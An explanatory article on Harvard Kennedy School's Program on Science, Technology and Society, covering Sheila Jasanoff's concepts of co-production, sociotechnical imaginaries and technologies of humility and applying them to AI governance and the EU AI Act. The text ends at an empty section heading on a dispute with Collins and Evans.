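# The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society and its approach to governing AI

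## What the programme is and how it works

The Program on Science, Technology and Society is a small teaching and research group at the Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard University's graduate school of public policy. Sheila Jasanoff, a lawyer and social scientist, founded it in 2002 and still directs it. Its members study how democracies decide about science and technology: which chemicals to restrict, whether anyone may edit human embryos, how to respond to a pandemic. Since 2023 the programme has also argued in public for democratic control of AI, meaning that publics and their institutions, and not mainly companies and technical experts, should decide how to develop and use it. The programme does no technical safety research. (The Kennedy School has another group with a confusingly similar name, the Program on Science, Technology and Public Policy, which belongs to its Belfer Center.)

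The programme works within science and technology studies (STS), a field that examines how people make scientific knowledge and technology, and how both shape society and are shaped by it. The programme's short introduction to the field, *What is STS?*, traces it to the interwar years and the early Cold War, and gives most weight to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn's book helped scholars see scientific facts as products of investigation by people with a particular training and setting, rather than as plain copies of nature. STS now combines research on science itself with research on the effects and control of technology. The first covers questions such as what makes a fact credible, how a new discipline emerges, and whether there is such a thing as the scientific method. The second includes how states should set safety standards, who should take part in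 technical decisions, and whether anyone should be able to patent a form of life. Most of the programme's own work is of the second kind but borrows tools from the first. For example, a scholar trained this way would examine both whether a safety rule reduces harm and how officials came to define and measure that harm as they did.

Jasanoff uses "social construction" to mean how things came to be as they are when they could have been otherwise. She explained this to Iqbal (2022) in *Fifteen Questions*, an interview for Harvard's student newspaper, in response to the worry that facts are not real if people construct them, which is how outsiders often hear the idea. For example, people chose to build the Hubble telescope and could have chosen not to. Her explanation is harder to accept for what astronomers see through the telescope than for the telescope itself. But the programme's work on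 policy mostly relies only on the milder claim that people choose what to measure and which findings to act on.

### Where its questions come from

By her own account, Jasanoff came to the field by accident. She took a first degree in mathematics, a doctorate in linguistics and, in 1976, a law degree, then practised environmental law in Boston for two years. When her husband got a tenured post at Cornell University, in upstate New York, the town was too small to support such a specialised legal practice, so she joined a Cornell programme on science, technology and society. She told Iqbal that there was no real discipline to join at the time, as universities had no way of hiring people into STS and no settled idea of what to teach. She spent twenty years at Cornell, became founding chair of its STS department in 1991, and moved to the Kennedy School in 1998.

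In an early project that set the direction for the programme's research, Jasanoff compared how different countries regulated carcinogens and was surprised to find that they had reached quite different results. She told the Harvard Gazette, in *Puncturing myth of purity of science, technology* (2022), that the project taught her "the same fact does not produce the same policy result". If the evidence does not explain the difference, something in each country's institutions must. Much of the programme's later research also compares how several countries handled one technology or crisis, and looks for the explanation in their law and politics.

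That also partly explains why a school of public policy houses the programme. STS has no standard home in universities. Jasanoff told Iqbal that STS teachers in an engineering school may focus on risky technologies, whereas a policy school suited the interest in regulation and power that she already had as a lawyer. Her book *The Fifth Branch* (1990) treated the scientists who advise regulators as policymakers of a kind. When the evidence is uncertain, advisers have to judge which causes to study and how to study them, and those judgements can sway the decision before any official makes it. Future officials therefore need to know how to question expert advice as well as how to obtain it.

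Jasanoff gave a short version of that training in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist* (August 2026). When experts make a claim, people can ask who posed the question, who claims to be an expert, on what authority and with what evidence. They can also ask who oversees or criticises the experts, how opposing views can be heard, and how disagreements are settled. The answers help determine how far a matter should be left to specialists alone. Jasanoff concedes that a close-knit community of physicists may be enough to establish a new subatomic particle, but people may want a longer and more open process for preventing infectious disease. Her questions help people identify where authority lies, but are less useful for deciding which of two well-credentialled experts is right.

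In 2022 Jasanoff won the Holberg Prize, which the Norwegian government funds for work in the humanities, social sciences, law and theology. In its citation, included in *Sheila Jasanoff*, the prize committee credits her with much of the vocabulary scholars use for the politics of science. The committee highlights co-production (the thesis that people make knowledge and social order together), sociotechnical imaginaries (institutionally backed visions of a desirable technological future) and civic epistemologies (the ways a public usually tests claims to knowledge). Students in the programme learn to apply these ideas to new cases, including AI.

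### Teaching, meetings and research

Much of the programme's regular activity consists of talks. The STS Circle meets over sandwiches on Mondays during the university term, and a scholar from Harvard or elsewhere presents work on a current question. The Harvard STS Program's *Events* calendar for autumn 2026 lists eleven of these sessions, on subjects including longevity biotechnology, the government of reproduction in Germany, antitrust law from Rockefeller to Zuckerberg, and how the US Congress has approached AI. Once a semester, the programme holds a larger Science and Democracy lecture, where a panel responds to a well-known speaker. Allison Stanger, a political scientist at Middlebury College, gave the autumn 2025 lecture, "Who Elected Big Tech?"

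The Harvard STS Program's *Secondary Field in STS* is in effect a minor for doctoral candidates from across the university, including those in design and law. Besides taking courses, students must give a talk in the Circle, though natural scientists may do a final project instead. The 2024 fellows included two people with Harvard doctorates in physics and a secondary field in STS.

The programme also has a fellowship for undergraduates. In autumn 2024, more than 100 students applied and 14 joined, according to the Harvard STS Program's *2024 Newsletter* (2024). The fellows meet weekly, pick a case and work through it with a "crib sheet" of core STS concepts. The next year's topics included social media's role in the overthrow of Nepal's government, the data company Palantir, and whether people have a right to refuse a technology.

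The most substantial piece of teaching is newer. The Harvard STS Program's *STePS Public Policy PhD Track* began in 2017, when the Kennedy School approved a special field in science, technology and policy studies for its doctoral students. It is now one of four tracks in Harvard Kennedy School's *PhD in Public Policy*, next to economics, judgment and decision making, and politics and institutions. The first three graduates finished in 2025, and their theses, which the programme describes in the Harvard STS Program's *2025 Newsletter* (2025), give a fair idea of what it counts as research:

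- Nicole West Bassoff compared how US cities and their citizens in the 2010s imagined digital democracy, and how local expectations about representation shaped what each city took progress to be.
- Pariroo Rattan studied street vendors in a New Delhi market. They embraced digital identification and payment systems even though the systems often broke down, and Rattan argues that these technologies supported a populist politics that favoured the governing party.
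- Hilton Simmet examined how leading economists in the United States, France and India turned political ideas of justice and inequality into methods for public policy.

Two of the three are about digital government, and neither compares a treated group with a control group, as an economist's evaluation might. Rattan's thesis is based on fieldwork and history, which can explain why people keep using a system that repeatedly fails them. A count of successful transactions would miss this. These methods are less useful for showing how common the pattern is beyond the market studied.

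Outside Harvard, the programme works through the Science and Democracy Network, an international association of STS scholars that Jasanoff also founded in 2002. The Harvard Gazette put its membership at about 600 in 2022, while a Harvard Kennedy School advertisement for a faculty assistant and program coordinator, in circulation in June 2026, put it at "more than 500". A little over 60 people attended the annual meeting in August 2025. Jasanoff planned to spend part of her $675,000 Holberg award on the network, partly so that scholars from countries with less money could take part. A summer school runs alongside it, and in 2025 it paired 13 junior scholars with 13 faculty guests. Graduate students also organise their own yearly conference.

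The programme's research projects have separate grants. Jasanoff described one of them in a May 2022 talk to alumni, which Harvard Kennedy School published. The project, which she led with Stephen Hilgartner of Cornell, compared national responses to COVID-19. It grew from nine countries to sixteen, with 59 researchers at 39 institutions. She put its central budget in the "modest six figures". Some national teams raised their own money, and many people volunteered their time.

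The researchers looked at each country's health system, economy and politics together, and sorted the countries into three groups. "Control" countries tried to keep the virus out. "Consensus" countries, of which Germany was the model, could not keep it out but agreed on the main findings and measures, at least in the first year. In "chaos" countries it was unclear who was in charge. The control countries included China but also Taiwan, South Korea and Australia, so the groups do not simply separate dictatorships from democracies. A classification of sixteen cases cannot by itself show that political arrangements caused the differences, and in May 2022 the team was still working on explanations. The programme's other long-running project of this type, the Global Observatory for Genome Editing, brought scientists together with religious, disability and civil society groups.

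### Money, staff and direction

The programme is smaller than all this activity suggests. Jasanoff told the alumni in 2022 that it was "a very small program" with one professorship, and that everything else ran on "soft money", meaning grants and gifts that expire. The Harvard STS Program's *Staff* page lists two people, a programme manager and a design coordinator who does not live locally. The post advertised in June 2026 was for one year, with a chance of renewal. The programme had fifteen fellows in autumn 2025, most of them doctoral students, and the Harvard STS Program's *Current Fellows* page shows that some fellowships carry no stipend.

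Jasanoff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the larger grants but not their amounts. The US National Science Foundation appears most often, with six awards between 2003 and 2020. The John Templeton Foundation backed the genome observatory, and the Hewlett Foundation paid for summer schools on expertise and trust. Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave a grant for "Ethics in the Lab" in 2019 and another towards the COVID study a year later. The Google connection is relevant because the programme now argues against the power of technology companies, though these were two grants among many and neither title mentions AI. Other parts of Harvard help with running costs, above all the Weatherhead Center for International Affairs, which supports the Circle and the undergraduate fellowship.

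The largest recent gift was $10 million from John McQuillan, who runs a waste management company and once studied under Jasanoff. It went to a new organisation, the McQuillan Institute for Science, Technology and the Human Future (Porter, 2024, *John McQuillan Jr. '87 Is Helping Democracy Keep Up With Science*). McQuillan complained that technology arrives "way faster than a democracy can manage it", and he wanted scholarship that would help state and federal policymakers. The institute opened on 25 October 2024 with a day of panels at Harvard, which it ran jointly with the STS programme.

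The programme and the institute are separate but closely linked. Jasanoff is the institute's cofounder and scientific director, and Harvard Kennedy School lists her seat on the institute's board among her outside activities, so the institute is outside the school. It supports the programme's lectures and summer school and helped to pay for the genome observatory. One of its researchers, T.J. Foley, coordinated the 2025 summer school and was a fellow of the programme that year. The institute also holds events elsewhere, including a lecture by Jasanoff, *A Constitution for the 21st Century*, which it hosted with the American Philosophical Society in Philadelphia in October 2026. With the institute's support, the programme depends less on short grants but just as much on Jasanoff.

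She remains in charge. She wrote the director's note in the December 2025 newsletter, and both her Kennedy School profile in May 2026 and the Harvard STS Program's *People* page in August listed her as director. She was born in 1944, and because the programme has only one faculty line, its future depends heavily on whom the school appoints after her.

### How its work differs from other work on AI

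The programme's scholars study the people and institutions around AI, using interviews, legal analysis, history and comparisons between countries. Technical AI safety researchers study the models themselves by training them, looking inside them, trying to provoke bad behaviour and counting how often it occurs. They usually produce a measurement or a method that another laboratory can try. If a company announces that its new model has passed its safety tests, a technical researcher will want to know whether the tests could have caught a dangerous fault. Someone from the programme will want to know who chose the tests, what gives the testers their authority, and whether anybody outside the company can dispute the result. Neither kind of research can replace the other, because knowing who chose a test does not show whether the model is safe, and even a perfect test would not settle how much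 risk a society should accept or who should accept it on everyone's behalf.

The programme took a position on who should govern new technologies well before it turned to AI. Speaking about genome editing in 2022, Jasanoff said that people in her field do not think it adequate to leave the governance of new technologies to the scientists who make them. In its *Mission Statement*, the programme claims a special focus on the life sciences, especially genetics, biotechnology and the environment. It developed its approach on other technologies, and how well that approach applies to AI is debatable.

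The programme differs less from its neighbours at the Kennedy School. The Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation, which includes the political theorist Danielle Allen's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, starts from democratic institutions and how to repair them, and treats AI as something that may damage or improve them. The STS programme starts from knowledge and technology, and asks how they change what citizens can know, demand and decide. The two groups also have events in common. The Ash Center supported an AI symposium that the programme helped to run in April 2024, and Allen was scheduled to appear at the McQuillan Institute's opening day.

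## Co-production and sociotechnical imaginaries

The French sociologist Bruno Latour introduced the term co-production into STS in the early 1990s to describe how knowledge and social order are made together. The fullest account of it is Jasanoff's *States of Knowledge* (2004), a collection of case studies she edited and introduced. She writes there that how we know the world is "inseparable from the ways in which we choose to live in it". Research funders also use the word, but for studies that scientists design together with the people affected. In Future Earth's interview *'To be inclusive, you need more voices'*, Jasanoff said her own version is more about what things are and how they ought to be.

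One of the book's cases is intelligence testing in the early twentieth century. The historian John Carson compared France and the United States, two democracies that both had to decide who should get scarce places in education. France judged merit through a standard, state-run school system, in which performance was supposed to count for more than birth. American schooling was decentralised, with little federal control, and privately run, numerical intelligence tests caught on there as an objective way to sort people. Carson traces the difference to how each country understood equality. The American tests could in turn produce inequality, so people kept arguing about them.

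Jasanoff contrasts co-production with two simpler views. The first, technological determinism, holds that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. If that were true, intelligence tests should have had much the same history in both countries. Jasanoff argues that laws and political institutions lead technology as often as they follow it. The second view is that society simply constructs its science and technology. Jasanoff still talks of "social construction" in interviews, but in 2004 she warned that the phrase makes "society" or "interests" look like a fixed cause that needs no explanation, when new knowledge changes them too.

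It also leaves out physical things. In colonial Mauritius, small planters rioted during a dispute with factory owners over a variety of sugar cane called Uba. According to Jasanoff, who takes the case from the historian William Storey, the British government resolved the dispute by giving the planters hybrid canes, which yielded so well that the quarrel no longer mattered. Politics explains why the government gave out the canes, but the settlement also depended on the canes growing well.

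### Four places to look

Jasanoff looks for co-production in identities, institutions, discourses and representations. The category "frontier model", a loose name for the most capable current general-purpose AI systems, can illustrate all four, though the example is not hers.

- Identities: the category turns a handful of companies into "frontier developers", with special duties and a special claim to be in the room when governments discuss AI. It has also helped to create a new kind of expert, the model evaluator.
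- Institutions: Britain's AI Security Institute concentrates on frontier models. It needs the category in order to know what to test, and its tests make the category more official.
- Discourses: phrases such as "loss of control" and "catastrophic risk" give officials a way to talk about these systems that differs from the way they talk about, say, biased hiring software. "Frontier" also suggests a line that everyone is moving towards.
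- Representations: President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used a threshold of 10^26 computing operations to decide which models needed extra attention. A number like this turns a vague worry into something that an official can check. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, object that it equates more computing with more danger and neglects what happens after a company releases a model.

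Models above the threshold may well be more dangerous, so the category is not arbitrary. But governments could have defined it by use instead, as the EU's AI Act does for many systems, which would have given the duties to different companies and the work to different experts.

### From nations to companies

Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea of sociotechnical imaginaries, or shared visions of a desirable technological future, initially to compare countries. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, a grant proposal by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling for a project due to start in 2007, argued that such visions describe futures people think they can reach and prescribe which ones they ought to reach. The visions can therefore steer public spending and help justify who benefits from it.

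Their opening example was Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist who became a national hero for his cloning research and was later found to have fabricated results. In one poll after the scandal, nearly 70 per cent of South Koreans still wanted to give his team a second chance, provided it really had the "indigenous technology" to make cloned human embryos. Foreign observers attributed this to nationalism. Jasanoff and colleagues thought Koreans fully understood the misconduct, but judged it in light of a hope that home-grown technology would secure the country's economic future.

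When Jasanoff and Kim published the concept in 2009, they tied it to "nation-specific" projects. Most researchers now use the definition from *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), a collection they edited. It describes imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", resting on shared ideas of the social order that science and technology can bring about and support. This definition doesn't mention nations, so a company, a profession or a social movement can have an imaginary too. A founder's private dream of superintelligence does not meet the definition, but it could become an imaginary if investors, staff and government agencies started to share it and plan around it.

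The original case was nuclear power. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim 2009) compares how the United States and South Korea developed and regulated it. Both countries linked nuclear power with nationhood, but in different ways. The American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might escape its control, and whose main job was therefore "containment". In South Korea the dominant vision was "atoms for development", and the state built the imported technology into the country's scientific and political life. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these visions underlay very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement.

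That fits what happened after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when no American utility began building a new reactor for more than thirty years while South Korea kept building. An accident breaks a government's promise of containment, but a government that has promised development may worry more about falling behind. However, South Korea also had very little fuel of its own, and American utilities were already cancelling orders before 1979 because of rising costs. Two countries are too few to separate these explanations. The Korean vision may also have been less collective than the definition implies. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries*, a later study of the fight over a planned nuclear waste repository in the Korean town of Buan from 2003 to 2005, found that national ideas of the good society had marginalized residents' own visions.

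Civic epistemology concerns how a country's public tests claims to knowledge, while imaginaries concern what the country wants from technology. Jasanoff offers differences in civic epistemology as one reason why countries regulate the same technology differently. She developed the idea in *Designs on Nature* (2005), a comparison of biotechnology policy in the United States, Britain and Germany. *Co-production*, a note on her website, describes the book as an extended case study of co-production. In her account, Americans expect rival experts to argue in public, and they trust numbers and formal analysis. The British rely more on people with a record of public service, and Germans on bodies in which the relevant groups work out an agreed position. An American AI regulator might then need a measurement that would hold up in court, while a German one might need agreement from a committee that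 includes the relevant groups. The argument can become circular if researchers infer a nation's habits from the same policies those habits are supposed to explain. It would be more convincing if a researcher identified the habits in one field, such as biotechnology, and then used them to predict what the same countries did about AI.

### Studies of AI imaginaries

Researchers first applied the concept to AI by studying governments. In 2022, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach published a study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all predating ChatGPT. As Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise it, all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and argued that its uncertain future called for state leadership. The governments envisioned different political and economic futures. Bareis and Katzenbach also described a "lock-in" effect, in which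 a government that has invested money and made promises needs returns to justify them.

Onur Bakiner (2023) analysed 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act, an unusually large sample for this kind of research. He found no single shared vision among the respondents, who held competing views about what AI is, how far law can or should guide it, and how much lawmakers should intervene in technical debates.

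Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos, one for each of the main camps in the debate about AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation concerned with human extinction, warns that superhuman AI would probably wipe people out and calls for an international "off switch". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen celebrates technology and markets as the source of nearly everything good, and treats regulators as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on present harms, wants research to serve marginalised communities and defends the choice not to build a harmful system at all.

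They put the same questions to each text: what future it describes, who wins and loses in it, what part science plays, and how much people can still change. They conclude that all three are deterministic, because each treats the future as settled unless people adopt that camp's remedy. That condition weakens the charge of determinism a good deal. MIRI predicts disaster if companies keep building and asks governments to stop them, which is a conditional forecast and an appeal to human choice, like a doctor's advice to stop smoking. The paper then finds similar thinking in the AI policies of the EU, the United States, China and others. But they acknowledge that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, so they can show that the policies resemble the manifestos but not that the manifestos influenced them.

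The newest of these studies is about companies. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, examined how the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The texts were two essays from autumn 2024: Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about a thousand words, and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times as long. Barkett did a close reading of both and picked out four shared moves:

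- Each writer shows that he is too sensible for hype, and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei criticises AI leaders who sound like prophets, and goes on to suggest that AI could double the human lifespan.
- Each presents AGI as the next stage of history. Altman traces a path from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age".
- Each admits to risks but folds them into an optimistic story.
- Each describes a future that nobody could reach without companies like his own, while hardly mentioning them as businesses.

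Barkett argues that if two competitors with different cultures and attitudes to risk write in the same way, their shared vision must come at least partly from the position their companies occupy. That vision supports their authority to say what AGI will mean and who should lead the way to it. States have long promoted similar visions, but unlike governments, these competitors answer to no electorate.

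The claim about authority is plausible, but the evidence that company position explains the essays is thin. Barkett chose two essays of the same type, written within weeks of each other, and optimistic essays by chief executives would probably have a lot in common anyway. Barkett did not compare them with the case of a similar company that avoided the four moves. Barkett also did not study how readers reacted, and so treats the essays as an imaginary still "in formation". A comparison with optimistic essays about AI by people who have no stake in a laboratory would help. If those writers made the same moves, the companies' position would explain much less.

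### Objections and replies

Some critics complain that STS describes how things came about without saying what anyone should do. One group argued in 1990 that scholars of scientific controversies could not stay neutral and should side with the underdogs. Jasanoff rejects the charge that her field lacks moral force, but she makes a similar criticism of Latour, who she thinks overlooks who wins and who loses in his accounts of networks of people and things. She argues that co-production lets people study power in places where social theorists seldom look, such as research methods, climate models and the membership of expert committees. It also helps people imagine how existing arrangements might change, by explaining why some last and others do not.

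Learning where the threshold for frontier models came from is useful because it shows that officials could have put it elsewhere. Where it ought to be depends on how dangerous the models are and how much risk people are willing to accept, and co-production doesn't settle either question. Jasanoff gives more practical advice in her work on "technologies of humility", which are methods for making decisions that start from what is unknown.

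Others find the idea of an imaginary too loose. In *The voyages of concepts*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2021) thinks that the 2015 definition packs in a great many elements, and suspects that the "collective" part causes trouble when researchers study something smaller than a whole society. Bacchi (2022), in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and WPR*, questioned how useful the concept was alongside her own method of analysing how policies represent problems, though three contributors to the same piece saw merit in combining them. Usage has also drifted from Jasanoff and Kim's definition, which doesn't require a vision to be dishonest or wrong. Correa da Silva (2025), in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the AI imaginary largely as a set of scenarios that interested groups fabricate for gain.

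The Harvard STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* answers that successful concepts are nearly always elastic, as "democracy" has been since ancient Athens, but that good ones also have boundaries. The 2015 definition does set some, since it would exclude a single blog post that no institution takes up and a plan that a company keeps secret.

But a clear definition does not make an explanation testable, and Jasanoff does not claim that it does. She calls co-production an "idiom", a way of interpreting events, and writes that it "begs for illustration rather than proof". A case from South Korea shows why this is a problem. *Public Deliberation on South Korean Nuclear Power Plants* describes a 2017 public exercise in which 471 citizens considered whether construction of two reactors should continue, and decided that it should. Researchers could easily credit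 the old vision of atoms for development, but they could have explained the opposite decision just as easily by saying that a rival imaginary had replaced it. They could avoid this problem by stating beforehand which result they expected.

Barkett's argument has a version of the same difficulty, because it counts an author's disavowal of hype as evidence of hype. Barkett does propose that a sincere caveat should narrow the claims that follow it, and thinks Amodei's caveats fail this test. Yet Amodei lists five things that limit how much intelligence can achieve, including the slow pace of physical experiments and a lack of data, and they are part of why he predicts a tenfold speed-up in biology instead of a hundredfold one. Barkett accepts that the list is real analysis, but still treats it as a way of making the optimism look calculated. It is hard to see what Amodei could have written,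 short of a more pessimistic essay, that would have passed.

Calling a forecast an imaginary also does not show that it is false. Barkett agrees, and says that the accuracy of the two essays is not the question. Policymakers will find it hard to set that question aside for long. AI systems have become much more capable since 2024, and rules that assume their makers' predictions are exaggerated could be badly wrong if those predictions come true. Similarly, even if the programme is right that people wrongly present AI as inevitable, the technology could still be as powerful as its makers say.

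Oldenburg and Papyshev, who address the objection directly, want governments to treat worst-case scenarios as hypotheses to test and debate, and to learn from incidents as they occur, as American nuclear regulators did after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. But they concede that an AI catastrophe might leave no second chance, and they do not settle whether the comparison with nuclear power holds. Much of their case depends on that comparison, because people can learn from a first serious accident only if they survive it.

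Jasanoff's own principle of co-production suggests a better way to study AI, because it requires attention to the material world as well as to society. Storey could not have explained the end of the trouble in Mauritius without knowing that the new canes yielded more. Studies of AI imaginaries, however, mostly analyze texts and leave out the technology itself. For example, Altman sums up years of research as "deep learning worked", and Barkett objects that this hides the companies, investors and choices behind it. Barkett is right that people chose to spend the money, but the method also had to work, and many well-funded technologies have not. A full account of AGI in Jasanoff's terms would need evidence about what the models can do as well as about who gains from the predictions. It would also have to allow that a prediction that serves a company's interests can still be right.

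## Technologies of humility

Jasanoff worked out her practical advice for regulators while developing the idea of co-production. *Technologies of Humility* (Jasanoff, 2003) argued that governments rely too heavily on predictive methods and need a second set of methods that start from what nobody knows.

Jasanoff began with a run of disasters, including the gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, the Chernobyl accident and mad cow disease. American theorists often blamed such failures on avoidable mistakes, especially in large organisations. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck saw a deeper cause in the new uncertainties that each technical advance creates. Jasanoff builds on Beck. If he is right, better forecasts will never remove all risk, so people also have to decide how to live with what they cannot foresee.

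### What prediction leaves out

Jasanoff calls existing methods such as risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling "technologies of hubris". A risk assessor typically estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and a cost-benefit analyst converts expected gains and losses into a common unit, usually money. These methods let officials compare very different hazards and let outsiders check the working. Jasanoff does not want to abolish them. In *We need technologies of humility*, a short piece for the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch organisation that studies technology and society, she described the focus on risk as "a valuable strategy, but limited".

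One limit of these methods is overconfidence. Analysts concentrate on what they can measure, so they give well-defined, short-term risks more attention than vague, long-term ones, yet the finished analysis looks complete. The methods also cut political argument short. People who object to a technology for reasons that don't fit the analyst's terms struggle to be heard, while the analyst's own value judgements pass as objective.

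Her last complaint is that analysts rarely revise their starting assumptions. Toxicologists kept refining their tests but still assumed that people are exposed to one chemical at a time. After Bhopal, where a leak from an American-designed factory killed thousands, the chemical industry improved its internal accounting and risk communication, but it did not develop a way to judge what happens when a company moves a dangerous process into a very different industrial culture.

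Jasanoff's article collects failures of prediction and doesn't weigh them against its successes. Climate modelling is an awkward example for her, since Zeke Hausfather and colleagues found in 2020 that most of the global temperature projections published since the 1970s had been accurate. But an accurate temperature forecast doesn't determine who should cut emissions, and Jasanoff worries that the forecast crowds out that discussion.

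Jasanoff thinks public participation should be standard procedure, but she also lists its problems. People may lack the knowledge or money to take part, they may come in too late to change the options, and a one-off event has little lasting influence. Openness can even make a dispute worse. In 1998 Senator Richard Shelby got the US Congress to require public access to data from publicly funded research. His immediate target was a Harvard study that supported stricter limits on air pollution, and Jasanoff cites the episode as an example of using access to attack scientific findings on political grounds. She concludes that participants need to discuss the substance of a decision, and she proposes four subjects: framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning.

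### Four questions for a regulator

To examine framing, a regulator would ask what problem a technology is supposed to solve and whether there is another way to meet the same need. The answer determines which evidence matters. For example, if officials believe that violence is genetic, they may never look for social causes that they could address. Jasanoff thinks few governments have a regular method for revising the first description of a problem.

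Vulnerability concerns who will be hurt. Risk assessors already sort people into groups such as children or the "maximally exposed", mostly by physical and biological signs. Jasanoff wants them to consider history, place and social ties as well, and to let people help analyse their own situation. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on AI systems that behave like people, distinguishes the vulnerability to illness and loss that everyone shares from the added vulnerability that poverty, bereavement or isolation can cause. It also notes that measures meant to protect people sometimes make things worse. A companion chatbot might do this by comforting a lonely user so well that they stop seeing friends, which a test of the chatbot's answers alone would not detect.

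A regulator examining distribution would ask who gains and who loses. Governments often hand such matters to ethics committees, which Jasanoff says frequently serve as "end-of-pipe" devices for reassuring the public after the important choices have been made. She also thinks companies are bad at this analysis. In the late 1990s, activists learned that Monsanto might acquire a technique for making crops produce sterile seed, which would have stopped farmers from saving seed for the next year. They named the technique the "Terminator" and forced the company to back down years before any product was ready. An earlier discussion with farmers could have raised the same objection more cheaply.

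Learning is the hardest of the four. The regulator asks how to tell whether the policy is working, but people can agree that something failed and still disagree about why. Suppose an employer's software rejects nearly all older applicants. The supplier may blame the employer's settings, the employer may blame the software, and the applicants may blame the decision to automate at all. Jasanoff would have officials openly compare these explanations, including those from people with little power, before settling on one.

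The four questions are simple enough for a town council to use, but they have no scoring system, so two regulators could answer all of them conscientiously and still reach opposite decisions. Jasanoff described the focal points as having "untested force", and the article doesn't compare decisions officials made with and without them.

A regulator deciding how far to leave a matter to experts can also ask the seven questions that Jasanoff gave Harvard Magazine in August 2026, about who asked for the advice, who gives it and who can challenge it.

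### The EU AI Act as an example

The four questions suit the EU's AI Act because lawmakers organised it around risk. Jasanoff did not write the questions for the Act, and the answers here are not hers. The Act defines risk in the conventional way, as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. "High-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, are legal but subject to duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. Limited-risk systems mainly have to meet transparency rules, and a large fourth group has few or no duties.

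Much of this is not yet in force. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave final approval on 29 June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots, start on 2 August 2028.

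The list of banned practices shows that lawmakers did consider framing, since they decided that some uses should not exist however well they work. The rules for high-risk uses mostly leave that question out. A company that sells software for sorting job applications will have to manage the software's risks, but nobody has to show that employers needed it or that they considered another way of choosing staff. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski made a similar criticism in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), arguing that risk regulation tends to fix a technology so that people can use it and seldom addresses whether they should use it at all.

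The Act does more to address vulnerability. It bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or social and economic situation to distort their behaviour in harmful ways. The 2024 text also requires some organisations to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must identify the groups it is likely to affect, the specific harms to those groups, and what they will do if the harms occur. This duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It doesn't cover most private employers, even though hiring counts as high-risk. An organisation can also complete the assessment without talking to anyone in the groups it names, which by Jasanoff's standard leaves them as objects of somebody else's analysis. The Act's preamble encourages consultation, but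 nothing requires it.

The Act gives distribution the least attention. It protects health, safety and fundamental rights, so it covers many ways people can lose out, including discrimination. But no provision requires anyone to work out who will profit from a system, whose jobs it will replace or how much power it will give its supplier. *The Last Vote* (2025), which draws on Jasanoff's idea of co-production, objects that the Act sorts risks by area of use and does not systematically address effects on democracy as a whole. This criticism is a little harsh, because the Act counts systems meant to influence elections as high-risk and sets separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Still, a slow shift of influence from public institutions to a few companies would not fall under any one high-risk use.

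The Act's provisions for learning look strong on paper. Suppliers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, and the Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. Lawmakers have already amended the Act to ban AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect this month. However, incident reports work best for events that somebody notices, such as a death or a power failure. If software made thousands of applicants slightly less likely to get an interview, there might never be an incident to report. The same amendment also postponed the high-risk rules before any authority had enforced them.

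One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, to which Jasanoff's seven questions apply well. The Commission posed the question in May 2023 by asking two European standards bodies to set out how a company could meet the high-risk requirements. The experts are committee members sent by national standards organisations, and many of them work for industry. EU law gives their work its authority, because a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The evidence appears mainly in committee drafts that few outsiders read. National bodies collect comments and settle disagreements by vote, and the Commission checks the finished standards. The process is formally open to criticism, and trade unions and consumer groups can take part, but they have far less money and staff than the companies. The people who will live with the results therefore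 have little practical chance to criticise the standards.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) offers a more practical set of questions. It tests any instrument for governing AI by asking who feels its effects, what harm officials track, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to put things right. Jasanoff's questions omit the last two. The Act gives everyone a right to complain to a national authority and gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. Someone who loses a job offer may find these rights more useful than a chance to discuss framing.

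Addressing all these criticisms would add to the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly bought the EU time without fixing this. Her objection is serious for Jasanoff's approach, because assessing purpose and distribution for every product would be expensive and could easily become paperwork. It would be cheaper for lawmakers to ask the four questions once for each type of use, such as hiring software, when they decide whether it belongs on the list.

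### The dispute with Collins and Evans

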